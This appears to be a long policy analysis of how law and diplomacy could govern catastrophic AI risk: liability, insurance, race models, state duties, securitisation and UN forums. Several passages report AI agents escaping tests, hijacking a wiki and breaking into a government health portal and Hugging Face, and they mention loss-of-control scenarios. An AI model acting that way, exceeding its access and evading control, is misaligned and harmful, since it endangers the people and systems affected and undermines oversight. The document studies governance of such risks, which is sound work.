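Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that American liability law was so unpredictable by the 1980s that makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to get any cover. Weil's proposal allows a company to train or deploy an advanced system only if it finds a policy it can afford. If insurers refused to cover these systems or charged too much, the proposal would amount to a ban, which some readers will see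 as an advantage.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil's most original proposal is that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm that is related to a catastrophic one.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage to a hospital. The court finds that such an escape had a one in 100,000 chance of turning into the $50 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that disaster was $500 million, so the company pays roughly that much on top of the $10 million. The company is charged for the risk before a catastrophe happens because afterwards there might be no company to pay or court to collect.

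Weil admits that current American law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process. He adds that harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that the awards would send companies a "very oblique and noisy signal".

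The last objection is serious, because a jury cannot tell whether the chance in the hospital case was one in a million or one in 10,000. The right award would be $50 million if it was one in a million and $5 billion if it was one in 10,000.

In the discussion under his summary, Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if the people in charge expect few small accidents before a large one. It could even encourage companies to eliminate the small accidents, which cost them money, without making the large one less likely. He still wants tort law at the centre of AI policy (Weil 2024, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*), whereas van der Merwe and colleagues would use it to fill gaps until regulators take over. On this evidence, their approach suits civilisational risks better, because the small accidents that Weil's scheme relies on may never happen.

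### Compensation across borders

Victims face further problems when the developer is in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He would have had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied, and the claim did not go ahead. Liability is harder to establish when a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A patient who gets bad advice can probably pursue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything.

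Tran looks to other fields for schemes that could help, such as the no-fault compensation schemes that the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX, the World Health Organization and UNICEF ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. People with a serious injury could claim without proving that anyone had been careless, even in countries with weak courts. Tran sees little objection to the no-fault principle for AI, but the difficulty is who pays. Governments had a clear reason to cover vaccine injuries in an emergency, but if they covered harm from commercial AI, the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits.

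Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The international conventions make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault and bar claims against anyone else, so victims know whom to pursue. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million of compensation, the operator's own state at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million.

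AI has no obvious equivalent of the reactor operator. Holding the company that deploys a model liable would often put the burden on small firms that can't afford it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making the developers of frontier models liable instead, with a cap so that insurers can cover them. He answers the objection that a cap encourages carelessness by noting that a company's solvency limits its liability anyway. That is true, but it means his scheme does not narrow the gap in the worked example.

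The nuclear layers add up to €1.5 billion, or about 0.003% of $50 trillion. The conventions' membership was also a problem. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a Paris Convention country didn't automatically create liability towards victims in a country under the separate Vienna Convention. China, which has many reactors, belonged to neither convention.

When environmental harm builds up slowly, states argue for decades over who caused it, and each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Liability claims over a gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to handle, because there would be no accident date from which to count the time limit for filing them.

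More money would not solve the main problem, because a compensation fund depends on members who escaped the harm to pay those who didn't, and a civilisational harm would leave no member unharmed.

### Why one careful country may not be enough

Compensation can't deal with the largest harms, so governments have to prevent them, and most begin with rules for their own developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects such efforts.

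In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

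A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. No team gains by changing its safety level when the two effects balance:

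*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ = 1. At this value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
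| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more rivals and more hostility between them generally increase the danger, though extra teams can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Openness about capabilities can also add to the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so this finding alone does not justify hiding results.

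A single country's rules reduce the danger much more in a race between two teams than in a crowded one. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if one government forces its own team to be completely safe, but their assumptions give an answer. Assuming full enmity, and teams that know about the law but not about any team's capability, including their own, the danger in a two-team race falls from 50% to about 12%, because the other team has less to fear from its rival and takes more precautions. With five teams it falls only from 80% to 75%, because the other four keep racing one another and the careful team almost never wins.

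None of these percentages is a forecast. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that precautions always slow a developer down. In reality, several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, and many customers will pay more for a reliable one.

The calculation is different if any developer, and not only a single winner, can cause the disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If strict rules cut that chance to 0.1% for nine of them, while the tenth carries on as before, the total falls to 1.9%, and over half of that comes from the tenth developer.

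The nine developers removed four fifths of the total yearly risk without any help from the tenth. But even if they cut their own risk to zero, the total could not fall below 1%. If customers who dislike the rules moved to the tenth developer, and its yearly risk rose to 5% as it rushed to serve them, the total would rise again to nearly 6%.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law already gives a state some responsibility for the tenth developer if it operates on that state's territory. The main text is *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent dangerous activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states, or at least to reduce the risk. It should require permission for such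 activities, assess their risks, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. The articles expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm.

They never became a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. That would fit an escaped virus better than an AI agent that deletes another country's tax records. However, customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also includes a duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

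The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out that customary duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It is a duty of conduct, according to Columbia Law School's climate law blog, so a state that takes proper care has complied even if harm follows. States must use "all means reasonably available to them", a standard of care the court called "stringent" for climate change, according to a University of Auckland commentary. They must also consider the combined effect of many small contributions. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog says the court agreed that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and that the risk can come from private companies as well as governments.

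All this concerned the environment, but scholars have begun to apply the idea to AI, with varying confidence. Walton had already extended it in *Duties Owed* to cyberattacks, the nearest case to a misbehaving AI agent. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy agents on their territory. Luo (2026) considers how a state could do this in practice and focuses on the companies that rent out computing power, since they can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. He doesn't claim that international law binds those companies directly.

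*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. It argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, but acknowledges that lawyers still dispute its exact content. The argument also relies on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", a very low bar that many new technologies could meet. The ICJ's "plausible indications" would be a more usable test.

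Recent cases show the practical difficulties of holding a state responsible for what AI agents do. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has admitted that its agents hijacked a German wiki and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. Australia could argue that the United States failed to take care. But Just Security notes that state responsibility usually arises only for foreseeable harm, so Australia would have to show that the American government should have foreseen the agents' behaviour. Even then, no central authority could enforce the claim, and the United States can veto any action by the UN Security Council.

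### What a few large markets can do

A worldwide agreement may be unnecessary if a handful of governments can regulate most developers. Most of the known computing power for AI is already in the United States and China. A developer based elsewhere will usually want customers in America or Europe, and a government can set conditions for anyone who sells to its citizens and bar those who don't meet them from its market.

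There are signs that this works. The German ruling applied to an American company. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. It also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. One report doesn't prove that EU law could compel a less willing company to report. Luo's approach would extend these governments' reach further, because a developer in a country with weak rules may still rent its computers from an American firm.

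The ten-developer example partly supports this view, because rules for nine of the developers removed most of the danger. But the threat of losing access to a market gives a government no leverage over a military project or a company that keeps its best model for its own use, and little over a developer that gives its weights away. A government also has to be willing to use its power. Axios found AI legislation moving slowly at the federal level in the United States, and Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, spoke of "complete political gridlock" in Washington.

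Brazil or Kenya can regulate the AI products that its own citizens use, but neither can order an American or Chinese laboratory to stop an experiment. Only the American and Chinese governments can do that, and each has reason to hesitate if it believes the other will carry on. An agreement between those two governments would cover far more of the danger than one among a hundred other states.

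## How the risk is described and what that changes

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would need a description of the danger that both could accept. An official who calls AI risk civilisational may be right and still make cooperation harder, just as a bank supervisor who truthfully tells depositors that their bank is short of cash may start the run that closes it.

### Who uses the language, and for what

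Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described his "civilizational concerns" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). They apply to AI that is more able than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such minds appearing somewhere as a new country. They might have hostile aims of their own, or serve terrorists or a dictator. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put much of the world out of work or change it too fast for anyone to adapt.

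At home he wanted only limited rules while evidence accumulated, because regulation can backfire and the sceptics might be right. Abroad he wanted much stronger measures, including an end to sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China.

In July 2026, AI employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible.

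UN officials used similar language to call for regulation. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared the fears of "industry insiders" about existential risk. He asked for agreed red lines and independent verification, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. A week later, in a letter to governments and companies, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026)). The letter also covered existing harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. Türk wrote that AI safety has to mean more than a reliable product, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*.

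On 16 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026)). He was using "existential" more loosely than philosophers do, since inequality can ruin lives without threatening human survival. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*, reserved the word for risks that could permanently halt humanity's progress, and said inequality makes the other two threats worse. Rafizadeh could say only what Guterres was "most likely" referring to by runaway AI, a term that a treaty would have to define.

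### Securitisation

Political scientists have a name for presenting a matter as a threat that justifies exceptional measures: securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has three parts:

1. A speaker claims that something people value faces a threat to its survival.
2. The speaker asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow.
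3. The audience accepts the claim, or the attempt fails.

The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. "Existential" here refers to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a state, a currency or a language. A defence minister and a philosopher can therefore agree that AI poses an existential threat while thinking of different harms.

Securitisation can get things done quickly. The United States Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But some of the surveillance powers that Congress meant to expire in 2005 lasted until 2020. In January, Amodei warned of a related danger, that people who think no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake will provoke a backlash.

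Buzan and Wæver later used the word "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to protect something larger than a state, such as humanity. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied why these attempts fail in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). In his account, they succeed only if the great powers agree to treat the threat as common to all. But each government also hears a competing description, in which the rival is the threat and the nation needs protection. Rivalry makes this second description more persuasive, so the powers compete over the thing that endangers them all.

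In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and said it would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments understood what the weapon could do, but neither would act first and trust the other to follow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Rivals sometimes cooperate, as both superpowers did in the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. But advanced AI might give one side a military advantage, which the refrigerant gases covered by that agreement did not.

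### How the same alarm supports cooperation or a race

Amodei's January essay expresses two fears that support different policies. The first is that nobody will be able to control a powerful AI system, which would endanger every country and gives rivals reason to share what they know about safety. The second is that an autocracy will control one, which gives democracies reason to develop it first. Amodei wanted an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, but he also wanted to arm democracies with it and called blocking chip sales perhaps the most important single action. In September he moved towards cooperation, while insisting that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

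The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps to explain why it matters which danger a speech emphasises. In the model, more hostile teams generally take fewer precautions, so a speech that makes each side fear the other's victory adds to the risk. Making both sides fear an accident reduces the risk, because a rival's success then seems less bad by comparison.

The replies to Amodei's September essay mostly described the risk in national terms. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. *ONU cere statelor să intervină urgent în cursa pentru dezvoltarea inteligenței artificiale* (Dima, 2026) reports that China's intelligence chief warned that foreign powers could use AI to destabilise the country.

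All this fits Sears's account, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reported that the two governments still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that month. Their national rivalry did not prevent them from agreeing on a specific shared problem, at least when the deal required neither side to slow down.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

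Critics often say that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how much the groups worried about each kind of risk.

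The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. People in the experiments worried much more about present harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so one fear displaces another.

The experiments can't show what happens inside governments. Reading a few headlines is little exposure compared with months of news coverage. People can also worry about discrimination and loss of control at the same time, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. In a more demanding test, officials would read the headlines and then divide a fixed budget between the two risks.

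*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025/26 student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, ranked the AI risks that specialists fear. It used Latin America as its main case and African Union states as a comparison. However, the ranking comes from a general survey of 17 people, including diplomats, technical experts and academics. Not all of them worked in those regions, so the ranking does not reflect the views of African and Latin American experts alone.

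The respondents rated seven risks for severity, for probability in their region over the next five years, and for governments' present capacity to manage them. Military use came first for severity, and loss of control came last. Even so, 59% rated the severity of loss of control as high or very high. Combining severity with probability gave this order:

1. military use
2. cyber disruption of critical infrastructure
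3. disinformation and socioeconomic disruption, tied
4. growing hostility between states
5. loss of control or malfunction
6. help with biological weapons

When Ebner and colleagues took into account the capacity to manage each risk, disinformation and socioeconomic disruption moved up to second place. One interviewee thought such risks look easier to govern than they are, because they are closely tied to social behaviour and institutions.

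With 17 respondents, each person accounts for almost six percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Ebner and colleagues also had trouble reaching African experts, and most of the people they recruited were men. The interviews may be more useful than the ranking. Several interviewees understood "lack of control" as the public's loss of authority over what companies build, which can happen even if every system obeys its developer. A delegate who proposes a treaty on loss of control may therefore find that many of its supporters want it for a different reason.

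### Objections to the frame

The most common objection is that company leaders profit from frightening people. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", and The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such warnings attract investors because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Expensive safety rules are harder on small competitors, and if every company slows down together, the companies that are ahead may stay ahead.

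Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Such a motive would not make his warnings false, and he also listed AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, which would be an unusual way to promote one. Similar warnings from UN officials, who have nothing to sell, lend him some support. But Türk, one of those officials, said he was sharing the concerns of insiders, so his warning may repeat Amodei's opinion rather than independently confirm it.

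Judging each request separately is more useful. Permanent outside evaluators would burden Anthropic and could catch it making false claims. Restrictions on chip sales to China would mainly burden its Chinese competitors. The restrictions may still be right, but the case for them needs evidence from people who don't compete with Chinese companies.

Governments also have an interest in how AI risk is described. A Tsinghua University professor argued in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025) that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. In the professor's view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling it, Europe's emphasis on trustworthy AI extends its experience in data protection, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The professor concludes that a single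 framework is neither achievable nor necessary.

This explains well why delegations choose their words, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are equally accurate. Tobacco companies and health ministries both had interests in how people described smoking, but the health ministries were right that it causes cancer.

A second complaint is that the frame draws attention away from labour and inequality. A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made this complaint in IPS Journal after the UN Security Council met on AI in September. She wrote that the briefing left out AI's social and economic effects, although these can be as serious as losing control of agents. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't answer this complaint, because even if the public can worry about more risks without worrying less about others, a meeting has limited time to discuss them.

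The omission is partly due to the forum, since the Council's mandate is peace and security. The language doesn't require it. Amodei gave economic disruption its own section in January, and Türk raised employment in his speech to the Human Rights Council. The critic also supports independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. She wants the agency to examine effects on people as well as on machines, so a drafter could address much of her complaint by widening the scope of the evaluations.

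How the risk is described can also narrow who is heard. According to IPS Journal, company heads dominated the list of outside speakers at the Council, and nobody from civil society spoke. In a survey by Ebner and colleagues, respondents gave the private sector the lowest average rating for qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, at 2.54 out of 5, and academics and researchers the highest, at 3.67. The usual defence of relying on companies is that only they know their systems well enough, but these ratings support having someone else check what the companies say as well as hearing from them.

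People who are more worried than Amodei have a similar complaint. He asked readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that the label discredits anyone who speaks too plainly or says something that seems too weird. Zvi has a point, because labelling an argument doesn't answer it. Still, alarm about AI has not stopped most governments from discussing it. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

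### What a drafter should state

A drafter can avoid much of this trouble by stating the harm, the mechanism that would cause it, how confident the parties are, and the measure they want. The table divides one warning from each of three statements into these four parts.

| Statement | Harm | Mechanism | Confidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | AI destroys or dominates humanity | Training produces destructive behaviour that people can't control | A real risk, but not inevitable | Limited rules while evidence accumulates |
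| Amodei, September | Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Misaligned agents build lasting networks of hijacked computers | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on pace |
| Türk, September | Whole populations lose drinking water, heating and banking | AI agents fail in essential services | Possible | Stronger controls and joint action by states |

The description of the harm should be specific enough for a reader to judge its size. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be terrible but not civilisational, because on its own it would leave many societies able to help. Türk's example could be civilisational, depending on how many countries lost these services and for how long. Both can be described without the word "existential", which delegates may understand differently.

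If a description of the risk explains how AI could cause the harm, governments can see where to intervene. They can also distinguish an accident from an attack by a rival, so one government can raise its fear of a shared failure without seeming to accuse another.

The **Confidence** column is the vaguest. An Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. This estimate gives a number and a period, but it is one person's judgement. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A drafter should therefore say whether an estimate assumes that the proposed measure is in force. If experts disagree, the text should give the range.

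**The measure** should follow from the mechanism. Suppose several governments fear that a fault in a widely used AI agent could shut down their power grids together. They could write:

> A shared fault in AI agents could cut electricity in most member countries for over a month. Our experts consider this unlikely in the next five years but cannot rule it out. Each member will therefore run its grid without these agents for one week every year and let observers from another member watch.

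Governments could sign this commitment whether they find talk of human extinction absurd or take it seriously. Each would also have to give something up, which makes the commitment harder to dismiss as a way of holding back a rival.

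## Choosing a forum

Governments need somewhere to negotiate a commitment like this one, and the place they choose largely settles whom it can bind. In late 2026 they had about a dozen forums to choose from, ranging from a UN meeting open to every state to a private channel between two. Four tests help to compare them:

- **Frontier states:** Do the governments that can order a frontier developer to stop take part? At present this mainly means the United States and China.
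- **Legal force:** Would a state that broke the agreement be breaking international law, or only a promise?
- **Speed:** How soon can the members meet, agree and change their minds when the technology changes?
- **Wider acceptance:** Would states without frontier developers regard the result as fair and apply it?

The last test matters in practice because a developer can move elsewhere if strict rules apply in only some countries. In the ten-developer example, a single developer outside the rules accounted for over half of the remaining danger.

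### The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly

The General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN scientific panel in August 2025. China supported both from the start. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called them "important platforms" for communication and consensus. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but the summary is not binding.

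Ten months is a long gap in this field. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two meetings.

In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly to back both bodies in a draft resolution, "Support for the functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and leaves out military uses. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026),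 from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters for the Assembly, approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Sputnik and other Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and cites a UN press release. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a vote on trade in the same session, so one of its two figures may be a copying error. The difference does not affect the result, because the UN does not count abstentions when calculating a majority.

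Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the countries that supported Russia's draft UN resolution on regulating AI, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among those that opposed it, and Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the European Union.

A government that wanted binding international rules could have voted either way on Russia's draft, so the vote doesn't show which governments supported international oversight. As EconoTimes reported, Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Norway voted no even though its prime minister had called two months earlier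 for UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. Russia had told the Security Council in September that each state should decide its own controls.

American hostility to the UN does not explain the result either. Only Argentina and Israel voted with the United States on the trade draft that day, but 56 other countries joined it in opposing the Russian text. The British delegate correctly said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus, but the committee held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved.

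The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December. If adopted, it would be a recommendation without the force of law. The draft received 79 votes in favour in committee, 58% of those cast for or against. That share is enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the two thirds the UN Charter requires for recommendations on peace and security.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member and can enforce them with coercive measures. It has only 15 members and can meet within hours. But its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a veto, so the two leading AI powers always have a seat and either can block a decision.

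The Security Council first met to discuss AI risks in 2023. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* recalls that China warned at that meeting against letting AI turn into a "runaway horse". The Council met again in 2024 and held a high-level debate in September 2025, which is summarised in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do to everyone else. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that states urgently needed a consensus on global governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu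 Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The American representative rejected any centralised international control and described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangered progress.

The debate produced little. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that on 31 December, as its two-year Council term ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. A statement by four of the 15 members has no legal force.

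By the next meeting, on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation described the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times gave a different reason, that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war.

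The outside speakers made fairly modest requests, none of which requires a world regulator. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

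The governments disagreed about much more. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia's delegate answered that controls belonged at the national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Two months later, the Second Committee adopted Russia's own draft, with 57 votes against. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that fast progress was no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures.

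The American position had softened in one respect since 2025. Kratsios told the Council that his government had acted to keep the frontier moving safely, which implies that advanced AI carries some danger. By 2026 the argument was mostly about who should oversee it.

### The dispute over global governance

President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but his officials have made better arguments than that phrase suggests.

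Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. A treaty written before governments understand the technology may require the wrong test, and nearly 200 governments could take years to correct it.

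Another concern is the concentration of power. In the 2025 debate the American representative argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". An authority able to stop any AI project on Earth would give great power to whoever captured it. Even someone who fears a gradual loss of human influence has reason to worry about concentrating so much power.

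Kratsios also said that a government's primary responsibility is to ensure AI benefits its own citizens and protects their liberty. American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but not a UN official. The November vote helps his case, because a draft with North Korea among its co-sponsors passed over the objections of the United States, the European Union and Japan. An American official could fairly ask why a majority like that should write rules for laboratories in California.

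The first argument for global governance is that American AI companies can put people at risk who have no vote in American elections. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, for example, but Australians cannot vote out the officials who oversee OpenAI. Bengio told the Council that the threat was one none of its members "can contain alone". If he is right, officials who answer to one country's voters are accountable to only some of the people at risk.

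The argument about knowledge can also support the other side. Kratsios's advice to build national expertise suits countries with engineers and computing power to spare, but most countries have neither. For them, a shared testing body may be the only affordable way to understand the technology. Fu Cong added that rival technical blocs would produce incompatible standards and so endanger security. He had an interest in saying so, because American restrictions keep China from buying the best chips. Still, incompatible systems would make it harder for countries to compare test results.

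Competition is another reason for a wide agreement, because a government will fear falling behind any rival left outside it. Some supporters of the American position make that fear worse. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* summed up Kratsios's 2025 speech as a promise that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". Other countries will find it hard to leave oversight to a government that intends to stay ahead of them.

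These arguments show that states need to cooperate, but not that 193 of them should have power over laboratories. The American objections are strong against a single world regulator but weak against shared definitions, joint tests or mutual warnings, and the United States agreed to set up a warning channel with China two days after Kratsios spoke. Supporters of "global governance" also want different things, since Barrot asked for common rules and Russia for national ones. A delegate will make more progress by naming the power an international body would have than by defending the phrase "global governance".

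### Coalitions

A coalition can avoid vetoes by leaving out the states that would use them, but its rules then don't apply to those states.

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 has tried to avoid that drawback. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 is best known for safety commitments by companies. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a less demanding declaration built on voluntary initiatives. By then the organisers had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Impact Summit", and safety was a much smaller part of the agenda.

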